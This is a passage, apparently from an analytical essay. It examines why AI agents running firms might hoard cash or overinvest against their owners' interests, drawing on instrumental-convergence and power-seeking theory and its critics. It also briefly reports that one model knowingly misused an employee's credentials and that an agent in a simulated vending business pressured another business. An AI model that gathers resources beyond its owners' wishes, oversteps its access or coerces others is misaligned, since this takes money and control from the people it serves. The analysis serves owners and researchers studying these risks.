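Shared errors are also harder to notice. With independent estimates, a bidder can see rivals drop out at 90 or 95 and reconsider. When ten firms using the same model are all willing to pay 115, their agreement looks like strong evidence that the target is worth 115, although it rests on a single estimate. The usual correction for the winner's curse also no longer applies. Subtracting 16 makes sense against nine independent rivals, but when all the bidders share an estimate, only the seller's acceptance, and not beating the other bidders, is evidence that the estimate was too high.

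If the model overestimates the prospects of a whole industry, perhaps because it forecasts a fall in interest rates, it will overvalue every target in that industry. Firms whose managers have no wish to expand them could then make a wave of bad acquisitions.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) calls this general problem algorithmic monoculture. As *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) explains, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that it can leave everyone worse off even when the shared algorithm is better than any alternative the firms have.

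Switching to another supplier's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Part of that gap is unsurprising because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but the more accurate models' errors matched more often.

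*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1–0.3 among people. This measure probably overstates the similarity. It subtracts the actual outcome from each forecast, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes". If the same bias affected questions such as "will this merger cut costs?", it would favour expansion.

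Even partial similarity between bidders would lower the second-highest estimate. A correlation of 0.75 between valuation errors would halve the part that differs between bidders. With ten bidders, the second-highest estimate would then average about 106, compared with 113 for independent bidders and 100 for identical ones.

### Separating error from self-service

Unrelated acquisitions, poor returns and spending that rises with cash can come from overconfidence as well as selfishness, so the direction of a manager's mistakes is more useful for telling the two apart. A manager judged on the firm's size should err towards growth, while one who forecasts badly may also make mistakes that shrink the firm, such as selling a good division too cheaply. When an AI orders too much, as one did at a café in Stockholm, this is weak evidence that it is pursuing growth unless it rarely orders too little.

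Comparing firms can also help identify why they overpay. If several firms use the same model but score it on different measures, and all overpay for similar targets, the model's forecasts are the likely cause. If only the firms that score it on revenue overpay, the likely cause is that measure.

A more direct test is for the owner to ask the AI for a forecast before each project, tell it how earlier projects turned out, and see whether its forecasts and spending change.

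| Forecasts after feedback | Spending after feedback | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Become accurate | Falls | An error that the system can correct |
| Stay too high | Stays high | An error it can't correct, or forecasts shaded to justify spending |
| Become accurate | Stays high | The score, or a failure to act on its own judgement |

When an AI manager's forecasts stay too high, the owner can give the same figures to a separate copy of the AI that has no project to defend. If the copy's forecasts are just as high, the cause is probably error. When forecasts improve but spending doesn't fall, the owner can change how the AI is scored and see whether its spending changes too. Continued overspending alone doesn't prove that the AI is serving its own interests, since GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts when its only task was to make money.

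The test needs many projects. Suppose an AI gives its projects a 60% chance of success on average, and half succeed. Over 100 independent projects, chance typically moves the success rate by about 5 percentage points, so a gap of 10 is fairly good evidence of overconfidence. Over five acquisitions, chance typically moves it by about 22 points, so the same gap would be almost no evidence of it. An AI that makes hundreds of small decisions a year can reach 100 projects quickly, but they provide much less evidence if they all depend on one assumption, such as falling interest rates.

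Owners could also test the AI on old acquisitions, but it may have read how they turned out. Spiro judged that the models had probably seen the answers to 27% of his questions. Owners can avoid that problem by testing the AI on new decisions and recording its forecasts before anyone knows the results.

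## How a goal-directed system comes to accumulate resources without personal motives

An AI manager can forecast accurately, have no job to protect and take no pleasure in the firm's size, and still keep more money in the firm than the owners want. It only needs a goal that money would help it reach. That goal doesn't have to be a measure of the firm's size, such as revenue or cash. A manager whose only goal was to keep a warehouse stocked might still gather resources to do so.

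### Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument about AI in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It starts with what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A very capable system might aim to cure a disease or to calculate as many digits of pi as possible.

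Money and computing power improve a system's chances of reaching almost any goal. The system can't reach most goals if someone switches it off, and it is less likely to reach its present goal if someone gives it a different one. A system that is good at choosing how to reach its goal will take all this into account. Bostrom therefore expected capable systems with very different goals to seek some of the same things, including survival, stable goals, better reasoning and more resources. He called this instrumental convergence.

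Suppose one AI manager aims to keep a factory supplied and another aims to discover drugs. Either can do more with $10 million than with $1 million, and neither can use money that it has paid to the owners.

### Measuring power across many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of this argument into mathematics. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they asked how well a system could do on average if we didn't know which goal it had:

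POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the system's present situation. R is one goal the system might have, and R(s) is the reward that goal assigns to being in s. V*(s, γ) is the total reward the system would collect from s onward by following the best possible plan for that goal. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward one period later counts for 90% as much as the same reward now. E is the average over all the goals the system might have, weighted by their probabilities. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the system can't change the situation it is already in. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average reward per period.

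Take an AI manager with $1 million to spare. If it pays the money out, the firm has one possible future, which is to carry on as before. If it keeps the money, it can choose among three others: opening a second shop, developing a product or buying a supplier. Whichever future it chooses then lasts indefinitely. Since we don't know the manager's goal, we treat its reward from each future as an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Then

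POWER after paying out = average of one number = 1/2

POWER after keeping the money = average of the highest of three numbers = 3/4

Each of the four futures is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them require keeping the money. So three times in four, the manager does best by keeping the money.

Turner and colleagues' own result doesn't require evenly distributed rewards. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four futures in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward goes to a future that requires keeping the money. They proved a general theorem of this kind for choices that keep more options open, provided the smaller set of options matches part of the larger one.

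"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that systems maximising their long-run average reward tend to avoid dead ends. In the video game Pac-Man, most possible goals favour staying alive, because death leaves the player with one outcome instead of thousands. Bankruptcy is a similar dead end for a firm, so a manager with almost any long-term goal has a reason to hold a reserve.

If the system can always move from one situation to another and back, in a single step each way, the POWER of the two situations differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose the owners would always return a dividend within a month if the manager asked, and γ is 0.99 per month. Paying the dividend then reduces the manager's POWER by at most 0.01, compared with 0.25 in the example. In Jensen's account, however, managers have to face investors' scrutiny to get money back, so a manager that acts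 to keep its options open will avoid paying out.

Turner and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that far-sighted AI systems tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their theorems cover only systems that follow the best possible plan in a finite world they can fully observe, and no real manager meets those conditions.

### Why an AI-run company would guard its assets

Arbel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the AI-run companies they propose. Their "resource constraint thesis" is that an AI needs resources to pursue any goal, so the AIs in charge of a company will look after its assets carefully. They emphasize computing power most, because an AI can't run without it. More computing power also lets an AI run more copies of itself and reason for longer, whereas food can increase a person's thinking only up to a point. They also count legal permissions, such as a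 licence or the right to use a trademark, as resources.

Arbel and colleagues see this dependence as useful, because a court can influence the AIs by threatening to take the company's assets. But an AI with a reason to protect money from fines has the same reason to keep it from being paid out as dividends. They acknowledge that an owner whose AI had different aims might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. If the company was doing well, they suggest, the owner might instead compensate the AI by letting it use some of the assets for its own goals. That would be a private benefit, and it could easily grow with the firm.

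The thesis supports keeping a reserve more strongly than it supports unlimited growth. An AI that can't pay for its computing power stops working, so it has good reason to keep a year's costs in the bank, but hardly any to keep a hundred years' worth. Whether it has reason to accumulate more than that reserve depends on how much the extra money would help it achieve its goal. For example, a well-run warehouse may need little more, while a drug company can always run another trial.

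### Why the overspending can look the same

In the earlier model, a manager who enjoyed size maximised N(I) + b·I, where N(I) is the net present value of investing I and b is the manager's private benefit per dollar invested. Valuing future resources affects the decision in the same way.

Suppose a manager values each dollar of reusable resources in the firm at λ dollars more than the owners do, because it can use those resources for its own goal. Each dollar invested leaves q dollars' worth of assets that the manager could later put to another use. If the owners collect whatever the manager doesn't invest, it maximises

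N(I) + λ·q·I

which is the earlier formula with b = λq. If λ is 0.125 and q is 0.8, b is 0.1. The manager then invests $250 million instead of $200 million and costs the owners $2.5 million, just like the earlier manager with a mild taste for size. An investor who saw only the spending couldn't tell them apart.

A faithful manager also keeps resources for future use, but N(I) already includes the value of those resources to the owners. λ covers only the value the manager places on them beyond that. If the manager aims to serve the owners and values resources as they do, λ is zero, and instrumental reasoning leads it to hold exactly as much as the owners would want.

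The two managers behave differently once they can also keep cash. A dollar in the bank is fully reusable, so investing it replaces a whole dollar of reusable resources with only q dollars. If idle cash earns what the owners could get elsewhere at the same risk, the manager with the further goal keeps all the cash it doesn't invest, and chooses I to maximise

N(I) − λ·(1 − q)·I

In the example, it invests $187.5 million, slightly less than the owners want, and keeps the rest. A manager who enjoys only the size of the business would still invest $250 million.

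The same motive can therefore lead to a cash hoard at one firm and overinvestment at another, depending on who controls the spare cash. If the owner starts collecting that cash every quarter, the manager may spend it on equipment first. To prevent that, the owner would also have to limit investment.

### How instrumental expansion differs from the human kind

A manager that wants resources for a further goal should prefer those it can redeploy, such as cash, general-purpose computing power and goods that are easy to resell. Shleifer and Vishny's railroad chief executive instead preferred track that the railroad couldn't resell. For an instrumental accumulator, q would be close to zero for that track, so the upgrade would have little appeal unless it was profitable.

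A goal-directed system should also be willing to shrink the business, unlike a manager who enjoys size. It would give up a factory or a division for more cash than keeping it would bring in. Closing bad factories is therefore weak evidence that the system serves the owners, who should check whether they receive the proceeds.

An AI that accumulates resources as a means to its goal also has no desire to show off wealth. It could look frugal, because luxuries use up money and attract the attention of owners who might want that money back.

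Retirement limits how far ahead many human managers plan. The companies Arbel and colleagues describe would outlast the AIs that run them. If each new AI had the same goal as the last, it could use whatever its predecessors had saved, so an AI would still have reason to save even when it was about to be replaced.

| | Manager who enjoys size | Manager protecting a job | Manager gathering resources for a further goal |
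|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred assets | Staff, offices and large businesses | Assets that work best under this manager | Cash and assets with many uses |
| Good offer for a division | Reluctant to sell | Refuses if the division makes the manager harder to replace | Sells and keeps the money |
| Luxuries | Buys them | Has no special reason to buy them | Avoids them unless they help the goal |
| Nearing retirement | May still enjoy size | Has less to protect | Has no retirement date |

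A long horizon also makes it attractive to postpone dividends. If the firm can earn 8% a year,

$1m × 1.08⁵ ≈ $1.47m after 5 years

$1m × 1.08³⁰ ≈ $10.06m after 30 years

An AI told to maximize the total amount it pays a firm's owners, with no deadline, might never pay them anything. If retained cash always earns 8% a year, waiting another year would always increase the eventual payout, so the AI would keep waiting. To an outsider, it would look like a manager who refuses to part with cash, even though its goal is to benefit the owners.

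Whether the owners should want to wait depends on what they could earn elsewhere at the same risk. If they could earn 10%, $10.06 million in thirty years is worth only about $580,000 today, so waiting costs them 42% of their million. If they could earn only 6%, it is worth about $1.75 million today, and they should be glad to wait. Discounting payouts at the rate the owners could earn elsewhere removes the distortion.

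Postponing spending for decades only makes sense if the goal lasts that long. Bostrom expected capable systems to protect their goals, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. In any case, an owner can replace the system or change its instructions. An AI that expects to have a new goal in five years has less reason to save for the present one, and may even hurry to spend the money before the goal changes.

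### When useful resources are worth pursuing

Philosophers have raised several objections to the instrumental argument, mostly when discussing whether a superintelligent AI would threaten humanity. Some of these objections matter less in a firm, because much milder behaviour is enough to cost the owners money.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that resources would be useful to have from the claim that pursuing them would be rational. Being a billionaire might help Gallow reach many goals, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. An AI manager may likewise judge that a new division isn't worth the trouble, however useful its profits would be.

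This objection is stronger against acquiring new resources than against keeping existing ones. A manager with free cash flow already has the money and often has to do nothing to keep it. The main drawback is that the owners may object or replace the manager, which is unlikely if they pay little attention.

Gallow also tested the argument formally, using standard decision theory and an imaginary agent with randomly selected desires. He found that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later, but he found no bias towards acquiring resources. Having many options isn't always an advantage, since they take longer to consider and may cause resentment.

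In a firm, cash usually leaves more choices open than a specialised factory does, because the firm can spend cash on anything, while the factory commits it to one business. Gallow's result therefore gives more reason to fear hoarding than building, though the biases can conflict. In a reply to critics, Gallow admitted having no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision, and said the most debatable assumption was how to spread probability over an agent's possible desires.

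### The trouble with counting options

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the way Turner and colleagues' theorem counts states. Turner and colleagues treat shutdown as a single dead end, so most randomly chosen goals favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the system can never leave. With enough of these states, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going to Dreamland. A sensible system would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, so the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

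The dividend example has the same weakness. Suppose the manager can pay the owners through any of ten bank accounts, and we count each as a separate future with its own random reward. Paying out would then be the best choice ten times in thirteen, which is absurd because the manager has no reason to care which account it uses. But the second shop, the new product and the supplier might also be much the same to it. If all three always gave the same reward, keeping the money would be best only half the time. The figure of three in four depends on the options differing in ways that matter to the manager's goal.

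Thorstad's other main criticism is that developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. If someone helps an old lady across the street, it isn't a matter of luck that they didn't want to rob her, even if we could list many more ways to harm her than to help her. Likewise, we can learn little about an AI by counting possible goals if developers have trained it, however imperfectly, to have particular ones.

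This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the count as a forecast, but considering the effects of training isn't always reassuring. Training a manager on closing cash would push it towards accumulation more strongly than choosing its goal at random would. Training can also turn a means into an end. Thorstad cites an experiment in which researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Similarly, if a manager were trained in hundreds of simulated businesses where cash always helped, cash might become a goal in itself. Hoarding it would then no longer be instrumental, but the owners would still not get their money.

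Thorstad thinks modern language models are unlikely to make such crude mistakes because they understand much more about what people want. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research. That is some evidence of moral understanding, but it doesn't show how a model would decide whether to pay a dividend. Understanding may not be enough anyway, since Mythos 5 knowingly misused another employee's credentials.

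Thorstad's strongest point is that even if AI systems will want some resources, it doesn't follow that they will seize everything. Most people pursue money to some extent, but few would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody seeks total control over humanity. But even a modest tendency to accumulate resources matters to a firm's owners. The manager in the investment example overvalued reusable resources by only 12.5 cents on the dollar and had no plan to deceive anyone or break the law.

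### When power-seeking predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the instrumental argument and tries to find its limits. In his model, an agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or bring them about with greater probability. If a resource improves an agent's chances of success whatever its goal, an agent with almost any goal will choose to have more of it, other things equal, and will accept a small enough risk to get it. Tarsney suggests money and computing power as examples, but calls this an idealisation because real choices nearly always involve giving something up.

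An agent's goal matters again once it has to give something up. Suppose an AI manager faces four possible futures for its firm. It can eliminate one and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 50% and leave the other three at about 17% each.

| Manager's goal | Chance of success if it eliminates one future | Chance of success if it backs one future |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the one bad future | 100% | 83% |
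| Reach the one good future | 33% | 50% |

Neither choice gives the manager more power in a sense that would let us predict its decision without knowing its goal. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict an agent's choices without further information about its goals.

A cautious manager trying to avoid bad outcomes and an ambitious one pursuing a good outcome may both have instrumental reasons to keep money from the owners. The cautious manager would hold it as a cash reserve, while the ambitious one would commit it to one large project. An observer who doesn't know the manager's goal can't predict which of these warning signs will appear.

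Tarsney thinks the argument is most predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since such power would help with almost any goal. It is much less predictive in a world where many powerful agents compete, because seeking power there is risky and means giving up other things. An online shop with an AI manager is clearly in the second situation, because the manager has to deal with customers, rivals, suppliers and an owner who can cut off its access to the bank.

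He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If a group of friends happily orders whatever pizza any one of them suggests, each of them has complete power over the toppings. Dividends are different, because a dollar can't be in the firm's account and the owners' at once. The manager and the owners therefore conflict over that dollar unless they want the same thing done with it.

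### Goals that need few resources

Some goals give a manager little reason to accumulate anything. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing new technology or hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. A firm set up to run one festival and then close has a similarly short-term goal, and its manager has no use for leftover money after the festival.

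A limited goal without a deadline is less safe, because more money may make success more certain. Suppose a manager has to keep a warehouse stocked and has an 8% chance of failing without a reserve. If each $1 million held in reserve halves that chance, the first million cuts it by 4 percentage points, the third by 1 point, and the tenth by less than a hundredth of a point. A manager that cared only about the warehouse would still want the tenth million, but it would pay that million to the owners if it put even a small value on their having it.

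An extra million dollars that barely changes the chance of success does not obviously serve the goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He examines two kinds of account and doubts that either supports the dangerous version of the argument. On a purely probabilistic account, the extra million still promotes the goal, but so does almost anything else that reduces the risk of failure.

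A goal of paying the owners rules out hoarding only if it also covers the timing, as the discounted payout score described earlier does.

### What an AI-run firm would need

For an AI-run firm to accumulate more than its owners want for instrumental reasons, several conditions have to hold together:

- The AI chooses its actions by their effect on a goal that lasts beyond the task at hand.
- More resources keep improving its chances of reaching the goal, or how fully it can reach it.
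- The goal gives less weight to paying the owners than they would want, or ignores how long they have to wait.
- The AI, or a successor with the same goal, will control the resources for long enough to use them.
- The AI can keep money from the owners or commit it before they ask, and could not easily get it back after a payout.
- The expected gain from keeping the money outweighs the risk that the owners will notice and any aversion to gathering power that the AI has learned in training.

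Skyfall AI's original plan for its AI manager fits these conditions poorly. The plan's six-month deadline gave the AI little reason to save for the distant future, and people were to set up the banking. An AI in charge of a drug company would fit them much better if it had its own bank account, an open-ended research goal and inattentive owners.

Owners can check some of these conditions by reading the AI's instructions and finding out who can move the firm's money. They can also set a payout rule that the AI can't change. It is much harder to find out whether training has given the AI a lasting goal that isn't in its instructions. A payout rule limits the damage from such a goal, but the AI could still overspend on reusable assets before each payment falls due.

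## Growth that no manager wants: dependence, spare capacity and selection

A firm can grow beyond what benefits its owners even if its manager has no personal motive to expand it and no other goal that money would serve. Scholars of human firms have described several ways this could happen. A firm may buy its suppliers because it can't rely on them, or expand because its staff have time to spare. Firms that pay out most of their money may also fail more often, so that most of the survivors are firms that kept it.

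### Buying what the firm depends on

The sociologist James Thompson proposed in 1967 that organisations should absorb any source of uncertainty they can't manage in another way. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed the idea into resource dependence theory in their 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*. The theory starts from the idea that one firm has power over another if it controls something the other needs and can't get elsewhere (Davis and Cobb, 2009, *Resource Dependence Theory*). General Motors depended on Fisher Body because few other companies could supply car bodies in volume, and Fisher depended on General Motors as its main customer.

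A firm that depends on one supplier can find a second, form an alliance, offer the supplier a seat on its board, or buy it. Davis and Cobb sum up the theory as advice to choose the option that restricts the firm least while reducing its dependence. Pfeffer and Salancik used the theory to explain all the main kinds of merger. Buying a supplier secures deliveries, buying a rival reduces uncertainty from competition, and buying an unrelated business makes the firm less dependent on its most powerful partners.

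This theory still depends partly on what managers want, since Davis and Cobb describe them as seeking the organisation's survival and more autonomy for themselves. But a manager loyal to the owners may also want a reliable supply, because interruptions cost the owners money.

A manager with no desire to run a larger firm can still make a wasteful acquisition by failing to consider a cheaper option. Suppose an AI-run shop would lose $3 million if its only payment provider closed its account, and the chance of that is 10% a year. The expected loss is $300,000 a year. The manager could remove the risk by buying a small payment company for $1 million more than it is worth. At a 10% return, avoiding that loss indefinitely is worth $3 million, so the purchase is better than doing nothing. But opening an account with a second provider costs almost nothing and, if the two risks are independent, cuts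 the chance of losing both accounts to 1% a year. The purchase would then save only another $30,000 a year, worth $300,000, and the owners would lose $700,000 on it.

### How strong the evidence is

In *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, Drees and Heugens combined the results of 147 studies, controlling for firms' size, age and previous ties. Where dependence was one standard deviation higher, mergers were 0.09 standard deviations higher, alliances 0.08 and in-sourcing (making something in-house instead of buying it) 0.15. These effects were statistically significant but small. A simple correlation of 0.09 would account for less than 1% of the variation in mergers.

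Dependence predicted alliances about as well as it predicted mergers. This helps to separate dependence from empire-building, because an alliance adds little to a firm's size, and a manager who wanted a larger firm would not treat it as a substitute for a merger. Alliances also went with greater autonomy (0.21), but mergers did not. Drees and Heugens suggest that mergers tie up money in ways that are hard to reverse. A manager who keeps buying suppliers when an alliance would do is therefore still suspect.

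Older evidence for the theory is weaker than it first looked. Pfeffer found in 1972 that mergers were more common between industries that traded more with each other. Finkelstein repeated the study with more precise methods in *Interindustry merger patterns and resource dependence* (1997) and found the same effect, but much smaller. Davis and Cobb add that a pattern across industries may not hold for the individual firms in them.

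Ahern and Harford (2014) explain the same pattern differently. They found more mergers between industries with stronger customer-supplier ties, but attribute this to the cost of dealing through contracts. If two firms have each bought equipment that is useful only for trading with the other, either can threaten to walk away, and a merger ends the haggling. Under either explanation, a firm may buy its supplier even if nobody wants an empire.

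### What an AI-run firm depends on

An AI-run firm depends less on staff and more on computing power, access to a model and accounts for making and receiving payments. Arbel and colleagues note that sellers of computing power could refuse to deal with an AI that has no legally recognised company behind it, because they could not enforce a contract with it. Their resource constraint thesis implies that the firm needs these things, but how it responds depends on how much its suppliers need the firm.

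In *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption*, Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) studied American mergers from 1985 to 2000 and found that they were more likely when the two sides depended on each other and less likely when one had much more power. An online shop needs its model supplier far more than the supplier needs the shop. The shop could never afford to buy a large AI developer, so its dependence is more likely to show up as spare cash, prepaid computing time and contracts with several suppliers. A much larger AI-run firm might in-source by building its own data centre.

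The AI that decides whether to sign up a second model supplier may be the first supplier's product, a complication human managers rarely face. If it recommends against the second contract, the owner can't easily tell whether it judged the risk of relying on one supplier to be small or is steering the firm away from its maker's competitor.

A firm that depends on others can also have a reason to make others depend on it. In one simulated vending business, an AI agent used its control over supplies to pressure another business.

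### Cash held as a precaution

A firm that can't control its suppliers or customers can still protect itself by holding cash. Holding another dollar is worthwhile as long as

chance of needing it × loss avoided if it is needed > cost of holding it

where all three refer to the same year. Suppose that being a dollar short costs the firm 50 cents in lost business, and that the owners lose 3 cents a year by leaving a dollar in the firm's bank account. A faithful manager should add to the reserve until the chance of needing the last dollar falls to 6%. If the firm's income becomes less predictable, that point comes at a larger reserve.

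American industrial firms seem to have behaved in roughly this way. In *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?*, Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009) found that the average ratio of cash to assets more than doubled between 1980 and 2006. By 2006, the average firm could have repaid all its debts from its cash. Firms' cash flows had become riskier, their inventories and unpaid customer bills had shrunk, and they were doing more research. A firm can turn inventories and customer bills into money in an emergency, so it needs more cash when it has less of them. Bates and colleagues found no consistent evidence that conflicts between managers and owners had contributed to the rise.

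Nikolov and Whited, by contrast, estimate that low managerial ownership was a key factor in the same rise in cash holdings. Their estimate depends on how well their model separates a manager's motives from a firm's circumstances. The two studies are consistent with both causes, but precaution alone can explain why a well-run firm would hold a lot of cash.

An AI-run online business may resemble the firms whose cash grew most. It may have little inventory to sell in an emergency, and a supplier of computing power can cut off service over a late payment sooner than most employees would quit over late wages. More faithful managers therefore hold a lot of cash at such firms, which makes cash a weaker warning sign. If 70% of self-serving managers and 50% of faithful ones did so, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.4, down from 3 in the earlier example.

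### Penrose and managers with time to spare

Precaution explains why a firm might keep money but not why it would look for new uses for it. The economist Edith Penrose offered an explanation in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). Starting a new line of business takes much of managers' time. The work takes less time as it becomes routine, and by then the managers have learned things that are more useful inside the firm than outside it. The firm then has capable people without enough to do, and the obvious use for them is another new line of business.

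Suppose a new shop would bring in $900,000 in present value and cost $800,000, not counting $200,000 of managers' time. If the firm had to hire managers for it, the shop would lose $100,000. If the managers are already on the payroll, have nothing else to do and would stay anyway, their pay is not an extra cost, and the shop adds $100,000. A faithful manager would open it. A year later the shop runs smoothly, the same managers are idle again, and opening another shop like it would add value for the same reason.

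Equipment can create the same pressure. If one type of machine makes 300 boxes a day and another fills 400, a firm can keep all its machines fully busy only by producing a multiple of 1,200 boxes a day. Any smaller firm has unused capacity, which gives it a reason to grow.

Penrose also saw managers as a limit on growth. New managers need time to learn how the firm works and how to work with one another, and existing managers have to teach them. A firm that expands faster than its new managers can learn will become less well run.

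AI changes both the pressure to grow and the limit on growth. An owner who pays for computing by use can switch off idle agents. If the agents' work on the new shop would cost the same $200,000, the owner could save that money by switching them off. Opening the shop would therefore lose $100,000, and a faithful manager should not open it. The pressure returns if the firm has bought its own computers or prepaid for capacity that it can't resell. Agents may also be much cheaper than human managers. If their work cost $20,000, the shop would be worth opening even without spare capacity.

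AI may weaken the limit on a firm's growth more than it weakens the pressure to grow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that human expertise takes years of training, while a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of running it. An AI that has learned to manage one online shop could manage ten without anyone having to train new managers. In a human firm, tenfold growth in a year would suggest that the managers had lost control of it. In an AI-run firm, the same growth is weaker evidence of a problem, although the firm still can't copy its warehouses, its customers' trust or its owner's attention.

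### Alchian's travellers

Dependence and spare capacity give a manager reasons to expand, but selection does not depend on managers' reasons. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were trying to do. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might call them wise although they were only lucky.

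Long survival doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, purely by chance.

Alchian's test for survival was whether a firm made a profit. Later economists also considered whether the firm kept that profit. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes this work, including a result by Dutta and Radner about firms that maximise the expected present value of dividends, which is what owners in these models want. Such a firm never lets its reserves grow beyond a certain level, because any further money is worth more to the owners as dividends. With its reserves capped, a long enough run of losses will eventually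 bankrupt it.

A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Each firm starts with $5 million. Every year it gains $1 million with a 60% chance or loses $1 million with a 40% chance, and it closes when it has nothing left. Some firms pay out everything above $5 million and the others pay out nothing. For a firm that pays out nothing,

chance of ever failing = (0.4/0.6)⁵ ≈ 13%

| | Pays out everything above $5m | Pays out nothing |
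|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving 100 years | About 25% | About 87% |
| Chance of failing eventually | 100% | About 13% |
| Average total paid to owners | About $19.8m | Nothing |

If the two groups were equal in number at the start, about 78% of the firms left after a century would be hoarders, and most of the firms that served their owners best would be gone. An investor looking at the survivors might conclude that managers are greedy, even if every firm had chosen its payout policy by tossing a coin.

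### Selection among AI-run firms

The firms in this example that pay dividends last 74 years on average, which is too long to matter to most investors. If the same gains and losses came weekly, the average would be 74 weeks, or about seventeen months. An AI-run firm that changes its prices and products every day might go through many more rounds of success and failure than a human firm. Its owner, or a competitor with the same software, could copy a successful system almost exactly, whereas human firms can only imitate one another roughly.

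Arbel and colleagues expect selection to shape the AI-run companies they propose. If the AI in charge gives wide spending powers to another AI with different goals, each has a reason to spend the company's money before the other does, and the money soon runs out. The surviving companies will be those whose managers share the same goals. Arbel and colleagues also expect selection to favour AIs that care about their own company, because those companies will run more efficiently.

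Neither trait is the same as loyalty to the owners. A group of AIs that all wanted to keep the company's money would pass this test as easily as a group that all wanted to pay it out, and an AI that cared about its company might see a dividend as a loss.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole economies. They expect competition to push firms to hand decisions to AI, because firms that insist on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive, and will lose out to the others. The result could be what they call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power.

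Kulveit and colleagues' economic argument starts from the fact that firms now need people as both workers and customers. Wages make up about 60% of American national output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would the spending that gives firms a reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues concede that people could still prosper through government transfers or by owning capital. But owning capital helps only if firms eventually pay their owners, or if the owners can sell their shares to someone who expects to be paid. Low payouts would therefore matter far more in such an economy than they do now.

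This argument is based on incentives, not measurements. Close oversight may not make a firm uncompetitive everywhere, and a firm that lets an AI spend without checks may go bankrupt sooner.

### What selection needs

Blume and Easley stress that selection can only act on behaviours that already exist. If most AI-run firms use the same model with the same instructions, they will pay out similar amounts, leaving few differences for competition to act on. Successful behaviour also has to carry over from one round of competition to the next. An owner who replaces the model every few months may lose any habits that helped the firm survive, as well as any that made it hoard.

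Competition doesn't reliably reward efficiency either. Blume and Easley found in a model that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because prices change as firms grow and a once profitable policy may stop being profitable.

Owners are the most important limit. The hoarders in the example survive because nobody asks them for money. If owners closed every firm that had paid nothing for ten years, all the hoarders would be gone by the eleventh year and the owners would have their reserves. Something similar happened to the many large American firms that diversified in the 1960s and 1970s. Selection favoured size until investors could profit by breaking large firms up. According to Davis and Cobb, takeovers and break-ups in the 1980s eliminated nearly a third of the 500 largest.

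Owners may find it easier to close an AI-run firm, since it has fewer employees to dismiss. But they have to notice the problem first, and a growing firm with plenty of cash rarely seems to need closing.

So even in human firms, large reserves, low payouts and purchases of suppliers never depended entirely on managers' personal motives, and we can't expect them to vanish when an AI takes over. A change of manager can help show their cause. If a firm held the same large reserve under a human manager and then under an AI scored on a different goal, the cause is more likely to be something both managers faced, such as unreliable suppliers or an owner who never asked for the money.

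## What AI agents have done when given a business to run

Researchers have put AI agents in charge of simulated and real businesses and recorded what they did with the money. Most of these trials test whether an agent can earn money. Andon Labs, the start-up behind many of them, has spent about two years asking when AI systems will be able to acquire real-world resources by themselves (technews, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, 2026). Owners also need to know whether a successful agent would hand over the money, but the evidence on that is indirect.

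### A software company run for 500 days

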